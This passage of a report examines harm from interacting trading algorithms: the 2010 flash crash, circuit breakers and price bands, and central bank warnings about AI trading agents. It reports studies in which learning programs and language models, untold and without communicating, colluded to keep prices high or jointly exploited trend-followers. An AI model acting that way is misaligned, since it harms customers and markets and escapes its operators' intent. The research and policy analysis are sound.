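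According to Goldstein, the programs learned to jointly exploit the trend-followers. When the asset's value rose, the programs all bought at once and pushed the price above the new value. The trend-followers then bought too, raising the price further. Finally, the programs sold and the price fell back to the asset's value, which Goldstein (2026) calls a "crash-like reversal" in his conference slides. For example, a speculator who bought at 106 and sold at 114 would make 8 dollars a share, mostly from trend-followers who had bought near the top.

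The abstract of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* gives two reasons why it's surprising that programs can do this without communicating. Once the bubble is large, each program has an incentive to sell before the others do. When there is no large bubble, the others have little means of punishing a program that deviates. When there was a lot of trend-following, the programs converged on a more complicated version of the price triggers that overcame both problems.

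Learned cooperation usually does slow, steady harm. The main exception is when programs learn to move a price together and profit from it. In the official account of the 2010 crash, no group of programs did this. A person who did it deliberately could face a charge of market manipulation, but in the experiments no person planned it and no program was told to do it.

The idea that clever traders can profit by reinforcing a trend is much older than these programs. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) traces it to De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, who showed that rational speculators may amplify the trades of people who follow trends. The 2026 paper derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a fixed formula. The theory is therefore fairly well established. The new claim is that several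 programs can learn to do this together, and the evidence comes from one team's simulations.

Language models could be among the trend-followers. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language-model traders in simulated markets usually reasoned about what the asset was worth, but switched to chasing rising prices during bubbles. Instructions that warned them about such habits made the bubbles significantly smaller. The paper leaves open whether this would work in markets with human traders as well.

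### Sellers' programs that learn to keep prices high

Much of this research goes back to an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, they had Q-learning programs sell competing products to simulated customers. In each round, every program saw the previous round's prices and chose its next price from a fixed list. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices.

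Calvano and colleagues measured the result as the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the programs captured:

Δ = (π − πᶜ) / (πᵐ − πᶜ)

Here π is the average profit, πᶜ is the profit under ordinary competition and πᵐ is the profit if the sellers acted as one monopoly. Δ is 0 if the programs compete fully and 1 if they behave like a perfect cartel. With two sellers, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9.

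High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn. To check, the researchers made one program cut its price for a single round after training had ended. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both then raised their prices back to the old level over the following few rounds. This response can make undercutting less profitable than keeping the price high. Suppose each seller earns 50 a round at high prices. A seller that undercuts earns 65 in that round, then 30, 35, 40 and 45 as prices recover. Its total over five rounds is 215, compared with 250 if it had kept its price high.

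The booksellers' repricing bots also reacted to each other's prices, but they followed fixed formulas and reached a price so absurd that someone was bound to notice eventually. Agents that learn to set prices could keep them 10 or 20 per cent above the competitive level for years, because customers would have no other price to compare them with.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used sudden changes in stations' pricing, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they responded to rivals, to infer which had adopted the software. Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at stations without any. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. An early version of the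 study estimated that increase at 28 per cent and found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption.

This pattern is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, which should also have helped a station with no competitors and a station whose only rival still set prices by hand. The delay is consistent with programs that needed time to learn. But the researchers had no access to the software, so they could not check whether it learned at all. A fixed rule that matches a rival's price cut within minutes can also discourage price cuts.

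Language models seem to need far less practice to reach prices above the competitive level. When Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices for competing sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, the models did so quickly. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the instructions considerably affected how high the prices went.

### How well the pricing results hold up

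The main objections concern how long the programs train, which settings the researchers choose and what happens when the programs meet unfamiliar rivals. Training time is a serious problem for the Q-learning results. In one typical setting, the programs of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour settled. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years to complete that many rounds, and one that changed it 100 times a day would need 23 years. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how Q-learning works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Training time is a weaker objection to the results with language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge about prices and competition.

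The learning method can also change the result. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. When the programs maximized only current profits, the first kind could end up close to monopoly prices, while the second kind priced competitively. This fits the hot stove explanation, since a program that also estimates the results of options it did not choose can correct a wrong estimate of them. The same change would probably help the fund investors.

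In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained programs until they cooperated, then paired them with programs from other training runs. Cooperation consistently broke down and prices fell to the competitive level, because each program had learned to cooperate with one particular partner. Cooperation survived only when the researchers restricted the programs' strategies. Firms in real markets rarely train their software together, so this seems a stronger objection than the one about training time. It would matter less if many sellers bought the same software or used the same language model.

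*Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) notes that most work in economics and finance still uses the table-based form of Q-learning, which can handle only a small number of situations. But Anand and colleagues list studies that found cooperation in auctions, in securities trading and among programs that use neural networks instead of tables. These studies suggest that cooperation is not limited to one algorithm, but they don't show how common it is in real markets.

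### The warnings from central banks

At a European Central Bank conference in Portugal in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. She added that investors so far used AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research. In the published text of her speech, *Agents of change*, she expects the financial system to become more autonomous quickly, with agents "devising and executing trading strategies". Members of parliament had criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in January for a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

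In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify market swings and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In its assessment that month, the committee considered what could happen when several agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

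In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the US central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) argues more generally that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or reliably predict what the agents will do. He proposes keeping some markets separate so that people can still run them.

The experiments support parts of these warnings. Learning agents can collude without communicating, at least in simple markets where they have trained together, and evidence from German petrol stations suggests that something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Agents with the same weakness can also all leave a sound fund. The September 2026 simulation of language-model traders, which produced a crash after a single false headline, supports Breeden's point about similar responses.

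Whether this is likely to happen soon in a real market depends on how much money the agents will control and how many of them will use the same few models. This is a matter of judgement, because nobody outside the firms has good data on either. Goldstein says researchers do not know which market participants rely on which algorithms, and Anand and colleagues want regulators to start collecting this information. Most of the experiments assume the agents are alike by giving them all the same program.

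Agents that use the same model do not always act alike. Thirty copies of one language model disagreed about whether to leave a fund in middling condition, but agreed when its condition was clearly good or clearly bad. Agents that share a model are therefore most likely to act together when the news seems to point in one direction, even if it is false. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and the German central bank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Such simulations could show a regulator which features to look for, but not how many agents already in the market have them.

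## What happened when circuit breakers and other safeguards were tried

Since the crash of 6 May 2010, exchanges and regulators have restrained individual firms' programs, for example by rejecting orders that are too large, and have halted trading across whole markets. How well these measures work is evidence about what causes the harm. Checks on each firm should prevent most of it if the cause is faulty programs. But sound programs that cause harm by reacting to one another would pass those checks, so only a measure that covers every firm is likely to help.

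### The five-second pause

An existing exchange safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading at 2:45:28 p.m. It guards against a chain reaction among stop-loss orders. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, the exchange pauses trading when the last trade would trigger a series of stop-loss orders that would take the price outside a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way, or less than 0.6 per cent. The trigger therefore depended on how many stop-loss orders were waiting and how few buy orders there were to absorb them, not on any one trader's behaviour.

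During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the matching engine executed none of them. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the engine then reopened the market with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. This auction pools the waiting orders and matches as many as it can at a single price.

Suppose the bids are 400 contracts at 1,056 points, 300 at 1,055 and 300 at 1,049, and stop orders to sell 900 contracts are about to become active. In continuous trading, the last 200 contracts would sell at 1,049, seven points below the best bid, and might set off more stop orders. If buyers use the five-second pause to bid for another 600 contracts at 1,056, the auction can sell all 900 at that price.

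The E-mini reached its low for the day just as the pause began and rose soon after it ended. CME Group, which operates the exchange, argued in *What Happened on May 6th* (2010), published four days after the crash, that the pause had brought in buyers. The CFTC and SEC staffs also saw a benefit, writing in their September report that a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and gives algorithms time to reset (reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010*, 2010).

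The timing of the E-mini's recovery is strong evidence that the pause helped, but it comes from a single event. SPY began to recover at about the same moment without a pause. Arbitrageurs may have carried the E-mini's recovery over to SPY, or buyers may already have been returning to both markets. CME Group, which had a reputation to protect, claimed that the E-mini's order book was much deeper than SPY's during the crash, but the official reconstruction found slightly fewer buy orders in the E-mini than in SPY at the low.

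The pause in sterling futures on 7 October 2016 may have made that crash worse, whereas the E-mini pause on 6 May 2010 had the advantage that other markets followed the E-mini. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, Stop Logic had also paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008. Comparing all those pauses would give better evidence than the 2010 pause alone.

In 2010 CME also limited individual E-mini orders, which could not exceed 2,000 contracts or offer to sell more than 12 points below the last trade. The sell program stayed within both limits because it split its 75,000 contracts into small orders and sold at the going price. Only the safeguard that monitored the whole order book halted trading.

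### Halting a share on every exchange

CME Group blamed some of the worst falls in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange slowing its trading while other exchanges carried on. Its own figures support this claim for two of its three examples. Procter & Gamble and the consulting firm Accenture reached their lows within two minutes after the slowdown began, but the manufacturer 3M reached its low almost five minutes before it began.

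From 10 June 2010, US exchanges halted all trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, whoever had moved it. The rule covered S&P 500 companies at first and later nearly all listed shares, with higher thresholds for smaller ones. Its weakness was that it took effect only after a bad trade. The first halt, in the Washington Post Company's shares on 16 June, followed mistaken trades at about twice the going price.

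Price bands, which began to replace these halts in April 2013, block the bad trade itself. Moise and Flaherty (2017), two SEC economists, describe the system in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. A central processor calculates a reference price, normally the average trade price over the previous five minutes, and nobody may trade more than a set percentage away from it. The limit is 5 per cent for most large shares and 10 per cent for most others, with wider bands for very low-priced shares and at certain times of day.

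If the reference price is 40 dollars and the band is 5 per cent, the lowest permitted price is 38. When someone offers shares at 38 and nobody will bid that much, a 15-second countdown starts. If buyers take the shares or the seller withdraws in that time, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading on all exchanges for five minutes and then reopens it by auction. During the pause, a stop-loss order that might have sold shares at one cent in 2010 cannot execute.

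Moise and Flaherty found that large shares had fewer pauses a day under the bands than under the old halts, while smaller shares had more. After a pause, prices usually returned to within the earlier band, and most of the 15-second countdowns ended without a pause. This suggests that the system was often responding to brief shortages of orders, like those behind many small flash crashes, and not to real changes in a share's value.

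They found no overall reduction in cancelled trades, which they used as a stand-in for trades at clearly wrong prices. Cancellations fell during the first phase, but they also fell in shares that did not yet have bands, and rose again once every share had them. The measure is crude because the data do not show why a trade was cancelled. Still, the result gives little support to a system meant to reduce trades at clearly wrong prices.

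### Checks on one firm's programs

Since July 2011, the SEC's Market Access Rule has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order, including their customers' orders, before sending it. Each broker applies the checks separately and must reject orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or look like mistakes.

Knight Capital's faulty server sent its orders about a year after the rule took effect, and Knight became the SEC's first case under it. The SEC found that Knight had not linked its order checks to its firm-wide limits. Citigroup's checks blocked more than half of the mistaken order in 2022, but the trader could dismiss a pop-up that listed 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Both firms had flawed safeguards, but these cases do not show how many mistakes such checks have prevented, because a blocked order leaves no public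 trace.

European Union rules known as MiFID II, in force since January 2018, require each firm to test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it and to show that it works in stressed conditions. The firm must watch its algorithms in real time and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, which traders call a kill switch. Every year it must also check that its systems could cope with twice their heaviest recent traffic. A separate part of the rules requires exchanges to be able to halt or limit trading for everyone.

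Testing is good at finding programs that send the wrong orders, as Knight's did, but less good at finding programs that do harm only when they interact with certain others. A firm can run its algorithm on a recorded trading day, but the recorded orders will not react to what the algorithm does. The repricing formula that raised the price of the book about flies would have looked harmless in a test against a seller who set prices by hand. A simulator that included other adaptive programs would be a better test, but no firm knows its competitors' code.

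### 24 August 2015

The price bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, amid fears about the Chinese economy. The main account is the SEC staff study *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose summary is reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Before the stock market opened, the E-mini fell by 5 per cent, the most its exchange then allowed, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. SPY opened 5.2 per cent down, was 7.8 per cent down by 9:35, and had risen above its opening price by 9:40.

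Many individual funds and shares did much worse. The iShares Core S&P 500 fund, which holds the same companies as SPY, at one point traded about a quarter below its previous close. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the 1,278 trading halts that day were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly exchange-traded funds), an average of more than three each.

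Investors had sent an unusual number of orders to sell at any price. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (2016), a paper for the New York Stock Exchange, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues report that orders to buy or sell at any price accounted for 6.5 times as many shares as usual on the exchange in the first half-hour. Many were probably stop-loss orders. At the same time, the quantity on offer at the best prices in SPY was 79 per cent lower than in July.

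Arbitrageurs would normally have bought the cheap funds and sold the funds' holdings, or something that moves with them. On 24 August, several safeguards got in the way of this:

- Many of the holdings had no current price. The New York Stock Exchange uses people as well as programs to open trading on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its listed companies in the S&P 500.
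- Some holdings, and other funds that could have served as a hedge, were in price-band pauses.
- Futures were near their own limits around the opening.
- A restriction on short sales applied to more than 2,000 securities after large falls. An arbitrageur who did not own the holdings could sell them short only above the best current bid.
- Firms' own risk limits, which the Market Access Rule requires, capped how much they could buy.
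- Exchanges might later cancel some of the trades, as firms had also feared in 2010.

Market makers told the New York Stock Exchange that they would have preferred to buy more but that constraints like these had prevented it. Each safeguard did roughly what its designers intended, but together they caused harm. A pause in one security left traders without the price or hedge they needed for another, whose price could then fall far enough to trigger another pause.

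The bands also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reads the SEC's figures as showing that 60 per cent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. After a pause, the reopening price becomes the new reference price. Suppose a fund worth 50 dollars reopens at 40 with a 10 per cent band. Buyers can pay no more than 44, so the price soon reaches that limit and trading pauses again. If it reopens at 44, the new limit is 48.40, and trading pauses a third time before the price can reach 50. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the halting rules had worked and that the trouble came from exchanges' uncoordinated rules for reopening.

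Another safeguard, the market-wide halt, was not triggered. US rules stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent. At their lows, the E-mini was down 7 per cent and SPY was down further, but the official index showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent because its publisher was using Friday's closing prices for companies that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange's cautious opening procedure therefore probably prevented the halt. Market makers still gave fear of a halt as one of their reasons for buying less.

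The safeguards were not to blame for the whole episode. The SEC staff stressed that 80 per cent of exchange-traded products were never halted. The QQQ fund, which tracks companies listed on Nasdaq, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although all those companies had opened on time at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' pauses to a jump in trading volume and a shortage of orders to trade against. The New York Stock Exchange had an interest in the question because its late openings were a suspected cause. Wilson and colleagues call them a secondary factor at most.

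According to Business Recorder, the bands prevented a repeat of the mass cancellation of trades that followed the 2010 crash. A sale at one cent would have been cancelled, but when investors' stop-loss orders had sold a fund at three-quarters of its value, those trades stood.

### What the exchanges changed afterwards

The New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting stop-loss orders, though brokers could still offer them. Its sister exchange Arca, which lists most exchange-traded funds, widened the range of prices allowed in its reopening auctions. Arca also began automatically extending trading pauses when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance.

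In April 2016 the SEC approved a change to the starting point for the price bands when a security has no opening trade. The processor now uses the previous closing price instead of the midpoint between the opening bid and ask, which could be very wrong if either quote was far from the market.

A further change, described in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan* (2017), keeps a security paused everywhere until the exchange that lists it has reopened it. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not. The exchanges also adopted a common reopening method, which extends the pause by five minutes and widens the allowed price range if the auction cannot produce a price within it. In the example of the fund worth 50 dollars, the price can then recover in one long pause instead of two or three short ones.

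These changes mostly concern how safeguards fit together. None of them made any single trading program safer.

### Paying firms to keep trading

Resting orders vanished in both 2010 and 2015, so an obvious remedy is to require some firms to keep supplying them. Since December 2010, registered market makers in US shares have had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price, 8 per cent for large companies. This ended stub quotes at one cent, but a firm can comply by quoting only 100 shares.

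The best evidence on stronger duties for market makers comes from Paris. In *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) return to 148 French crashes from 2013 that they had studied before. Firms with market-making contracts bought when a single share fell but sold when many fell at once.

The contract helps to explain why. A firm had to quote prices to buy and sell for 95 per cent of the trading session, but the quotes usually did not have to be close to the best price. The session lasted eight and a half hours, so if the exchange checked this daily, a firm could be absent for 25 minutes, longer than the average fall of nine and a half minutes. Firms got no extra reward for staying during a crash, just the normal rebate of about 20 euros per million euros traded. Even a firm that bought in every trade during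 a fall would have earned about 160 euros, a small fraction of what the banks lost on average in an isolated fall.

Bellia and colleagues estimate that the contracted firms still made about 19 million euros in total before fees in 2013, mostly in calm conditions. A firm could therefore accept the contract, earn money on ordinary days and withdraw when several shares fell together. However, the evidence that these firms sell when many shares fall is thin, because it comes from only two days.

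Bellia and colleagues also examined moments when selling was just as heavy but no crash followed. The main difference was that slower, ordinary investors bought far more at those moments. The contracted firms often sold then too. This suggests that attracting slower buyers may help more than placing stricter obligations on fast traders, and a pause in trading is one way to give those buyers time to arrive. But the Paris exchange's price limits did not stop trading in any of the 148 falls, because none was large enough to trigger them.

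Some evidence supports contracts with designated market makers. Bellia and colleagues cite a study by Anand and Venkataraman, which found that designated market makers reduced the damage when high-frequency traders withdrew together. Wilson and colleagues report that the New York Stock Exchange's designated market makers committed 6.4 times their usual amount of money to the opening auctions on 24 August 2015. The exchange promotes these firms as a selling point, but the figure does at least show that they traded when others had left.

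### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A circuit breaker may also cause the selling it is meant to stop. If investors expect trading to halt when prices fall 7 per cent, those who want to get out have a reason to sell at 6 per cent. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how a circuit breaker can deepen a fall in prices. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their positions during a halt, so they sell as one approaches. Their selling lowers the price further, which makes the halt more likely. In this model, the rule creates the feedback loop even though every investor behaves sensibly.

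In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 per cent fall in the main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of the rule, and again on 7 January, each time reaching the second limit within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule after four days. Share prices might have fallen anyway, but the speed of the second falls is hard to explain unless investors were rushing to sell before the market closed. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so investors who had just seen one halt knew the market could soon close for the day.

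The US record is mixed. On 27 October 1997, when the US market-wide halt was first used, prices fell quickly to a second limit after trading resumed. Goldstein and Kavajecz found in a 2004 study that traders had brought their trades forward. In March 2020, falls of 7 per cent halted the US market on four days, but it never reached the next limit, at 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed those days and found no significant magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt. Its members had designed or operated the rule, so it was not independent. The wider gap between the limits may help explain the difference from 1997, as may the scale of the pandemic news, which gave investors reasons to sell at any level.

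### How the rules stand in 2026

Most of the safeguards introduced after 2010 are now permanent.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Logic pauses | Everyone trading a futures contract on CME | In use, under the exchange's own rules |
| Price bands | Everyone trading a particular US share or fund | Permanent since 2019 |
| Market-wide halts at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent | All US share trading | Permanent since 2022 |
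| Market Access Rule | One broker's orders and its customers' | In force since 2011 |
| EU testing and kill-switch rules | One firm's programs | In force since 2018 |
| EU market-making contracts | Firms that regularly make markets by algorithm | In force since 2018, with exemptions in exceptional conditions |

US futures rules are lighter than European ones. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm, but it withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broad principles that leave the details to the exchanges. The market where the 2010 crash began therefore still depends largely on CME's own safeguards. Cryptocurrency exchanges had no shared trading halt during the wave of forced sales in October 2025.

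Safeguards can also malfunction. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes price bands for New York-listed shares halted trading in dozens of securities. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185, and the exchange cancelled the trades.

The Bank of England has been exploring kill switches for AI trading agents. A kill switch works well for a firm that can see its own program malfunctioning. In a crash like that of 6 May 2010, someone would first have to decide which of several programs to turn off when all were working normally, and turning off those still buying would make the fall worse.

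## Whether the harm lay in the interaction or in a faulty part

No program was clearly at fault in the 2010 crash or the booksellers' spiral, which makes it harder to decide which one to turn off. The harm can be attributed to the loop between the programs, to a badly designed program, or to the lack of anyone responsible for the market as a whole. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different conclusions about who should have acted differently.

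### Three readings of the same events

On the interaction reading, the programs followed their rules and the feedback loop between them caused the harm. Some of the best evidence comes from the sell program, which sold faster while the price was rising after the low than it had during the fall. Its rule was the same throughout, so the difference must have come from the rest of the market. The high-frequency traders also reacted to falling prices much as they had on the three days before, when no crash followed.

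The book is an even cleaner example, because the two sellers' formulas were a problem only as a pair.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, minor failures can combine unexpectedly and cause a catastrophe, even if each part appears to work as intended. According to Jonathan Davis in *The Spectator*, a working group at the Bank for International Settlements came to a similar view of fast trading. It rejected the idea that high-frequency trading was the key trigger in 2010, but warned that it could speed up and spread shocks that began elsewhere, as portfolio insurance had.

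According to the faulty-part reading, an algorithm that does exactly what its maker specified can still be faulty, because the specification itself can be bad. Somebody chose to sell 4.1 billion dollars' worth of contracts with no price limit, and somebody chose a pricing formula with no ceiling. On this view, calling the result "emergent" makes it sound like a natural event and excuses the people who made those choices.

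The need for controls was known before the crash. *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), a newsletter article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago two months earlier, said that a well-built algorithm contains controls such as price and quantity limits. It also stressed that people decide how to program and test these systems and when to switch them on. Firms sometimes gave up controls deliberately because checking each order takes time. The futures broker MF Global had removed trade limits to speed up its trading, and in February 2008 a rogue trader there lost $141.5 million. The fund behind the sell program also knew a more careful method, which it had used for its earlier sale.

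After the official report came out, WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the sell algorithm "the face of evil behind the crash". Its writer was disappointed, having hoped for a tangle of causes that academics would argue over for decades. (He got his wish.)

The difficulty with the faulty-part reading is that plenty of price limits were in place on 6 May. They triggered both the share-trading firms' automatic pauses and small investors' stop-loss orders, and both made the fall worse. A control that protects one firm can hurt the market when many firms have it. A well-designed program would therefore have to suit a market full of similar programs, and accepting that means accepting much of the interaction reading.

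WatersTechnology's article also supports the third reading, that oversight was missing. US share markets used to rely on specialists, firms with a duty to keep trading orderly in particular shares. By 2010, according to the article, nothing stopped high-frequency traders from withdrawing and speeding up a fall. Nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying either, and each US regulator oversaw only one of the two linked markets. No regulator had a single record of orders across the share exchanges. The SEC had proposed a reporting system for large traders before the crash, but it published its plan for a consolidated audit trail only afterwards. Amazon could have checked for absurd prices on its site, but apparently no such check stopped the book's price from spiralling.

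Hammond and colleagues give a general reason to expect such gaps, which is that many risks from interacting agents are collective action problems that private firms will do too little about on their own. A firm that keeps buying in a crash bears the losses, while everyone benefits from the steadier price. Hammond and colleagues also compare the spread of responsibility across many systems to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present.

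A duty to keep trading does not fully solve the problem. New York had specialists on 19 October 1987 and prices still fell by a fifth, and the French firms under contract in 2013 sold when many shares fell at once. The five-second pause in the E-mini is the strongest point for the oversight reading, because the exchange's safeguard acted on the whole market without anyone having to work out whose program was to blame.

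### Applying the sorting questions

The three questions from the start of this report have different answers for the two cases. The crash has two columns because the E-mini and individual shares fell for partly different reasons.

| Question | E-mini, 6 May 2010 | Individual shares, 6 May 2010 | The book about flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did each program do what its maker specified? | Apparently yes, though outsiders have not seen most of the code | Apparently yes | Apparently yes |
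| Would any one of them, alone in ordinary conditions, have done the harm? | Probably not | No | No |
| Would changing a single one have prevented it? | Probably yes for the sell program, no for any one high-frequency trader | No for any one firm's pause | Yes for either bot |

The E-mini sale would probably not have been so destructive without other trading programs. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate for a sale this fast is more than enough to explain the whole fall, but the sale was fast only because its rule followed the market's volume, which other traders, many of them programs, had pushed up. Without the adjustment for speed, Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula explains only a small part of the fall. However, if the volume rose mainly because people were panicking about Greece, the sale would have been fast, and perhaps destructive, even without other programs.

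The third question separates the cases more. In the E-mini crash, changing one program would have made more difference than any other single change. In the book spiral, changing either bot would have worked, so by this test either both were faulty or neither was. The faulty-part reading therefore explains the E-mini crash better, though a charge of carelessness fits the book spiral better. A seller loses nothing by capping a book's price, while a fund that fears a further fall has some reason to want its hedge finished at any price.

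### Why one preventable step does not settle it

Even if changing one part would have prevented the harm, the harm didn't necessarily come from that part. When there are only two programs, a "yes" to the third question is exactly what we would expect if the harm came from their interaction.

If two programs cause harm together but neither would alone, then switching off either one would prevent the harm. Finding that a change to one program would have prevented the harm is therefore not evidence against the view that the harm lay in their interaction.

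With more than two programs, the harm can lie either in the interaction or in a faulty part. Suppose ten firms each bid for 100 shares, and the price collapses if total bids fall below 500 shares.

- Eight firms pause. Bids for 200 shares remain, and if one of the eight had stayed, there would have been 300. No single firm could have prevented the collapse.
- Six firms pause. Bids for 400 remain, and one more firm would have made 500. Any of the six could have prevented it.

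The programs are equally well or badly designed in both versions. What changes the answer is how close the market was to the edge.

A "yes" to the second question, as at Knight Capital, would refute the interaction reading. But rejecting the faulty-part reading as an explanation of how the harm happened does not clear anyone of blame. If a patient takes two medicines that are safe separately and bleeds because of the combination, neither pill is defective, and leaving out either would have prevented the bleeding. The doctor who prescribed both is still at fault if the reference books listed the interaction.

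Courts often face a similar question, because liability commonly depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, as Hammond and colleagues explain. If neither the developer nor the user of an AI agent intended a harm or should reasonably have expected it, neither may be liable. Courts have so far said little about what people should expect of such agents. Once it is clear who is responsible for each agent, the existing doctrine of joint and several liability can help, because it lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible.

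### Three things "unforeseen" can mean

Hammond and colleagues say that trading programs entered an "unexpected" feedback loop in 2010. "Unexpected" could mean three things here, and whether anyone is excused depends on which one applies.

In both cases, the programs could not represent the harm. The sell program's rule did not take price into account, and the booksellers' formulas apparently used no information about the book except a rival's price. But we can infer little about the owners from these limits, because people chose the inputs.

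It is hard to test whether the makers of an algorithm considered the danger beforehand, since trading records contain actions and not thoughts. The booksellers probably never considered a spiral, because they let their prices climb for at least ten days. Several firms involved in the flash crash had considered part of the danger. CME had built Stop Logic to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, and the share-trading firms had planned for a sudden fall, which is why their programs paused. But none of them knew how the others' precautions would work at the same moment. The official account explains why the fund wanted to sell, but it's not clear whether anyone there asked what a volume rule would do once the fund's own sales were adding to the volume.

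Or it may mean that nobody could have known, which is false for the book. Eisen worked out both formulas from a public web page, and either seller could have done the same.

Nobody could have predicted this particular crash. Even estimates made years later disagree widely about how far the sale should have moved the price, and nobody outside the intermediaries knew exactly how much they would hold before selling. But a crash of this kind did not need to be a surprise. *Feedback effects and changes in diversity of trading strategies*, a review for the UK government after the crash, says that the potential for such crises already exists, even if the conditions that would bring them out have not yet arisen.

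### What people had warned about

Before May 2010, some people who had learned from the 1987 crash had already written that automated selling can trigger more selling. In 2000, a mathematical paper by Schönbucher and Wilmott analysed how hedging affects prices in illiquid markets. Wilmott's *High-frequency Trading* later mentioned this work. In 2002, Danielsson and Shin described how rules that protect each bank can make all of them sell together.

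The most public warning came in July 2009, when Paul Wilmott, a specialist in quantitative finance, wrote a New York Times article titled "Hurrying Into the Next Panic" (The Reformed Broker, *Paul Wilmott on High Frequency Trading*, 2009). He recounted the history of portfolio insurance, including the loop in which each round of sales set off the next. He thought that by 1987 the problem was how many people followed the strategy and how much of the market they controlled together.

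The New Republic's *Is High Frequency Trading Really So Bad?* answered the same day that Wilmott's logic was "sorely off". Its writer argued that only one strategy that used algorithms had failed. To him, calling all fast trading dangerous was like concluding from the first failed aeroplane that flying is suicidal. He had a point, since high-frequency trading is a way of carrying out many strategies, and the programs in the E-mini market in 2010 did not share a formula. But he also accepted that if portfolio insurance were a new invention, high-frequency trading would be the way to carry it out. He did not address Wilmott's more specific claim, that a rule can be safe for a few users and dangerous when its users control enough of the market.

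Public concern at the time was often about other harms. In the same week, The Economist's *Rise of the machines* (2009) reported worries among investors and regulators, starting with the complaint that fast traders were gouging other investors. In January 2010 the SEC's chairman did ask whether the systems of high-frequency traders might "present systemic risk", and the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), which invited public comment on how the share market worked, had a separate heading for systemic risks. But the SEC had only asked about these risks, and the crash came less than four months later.

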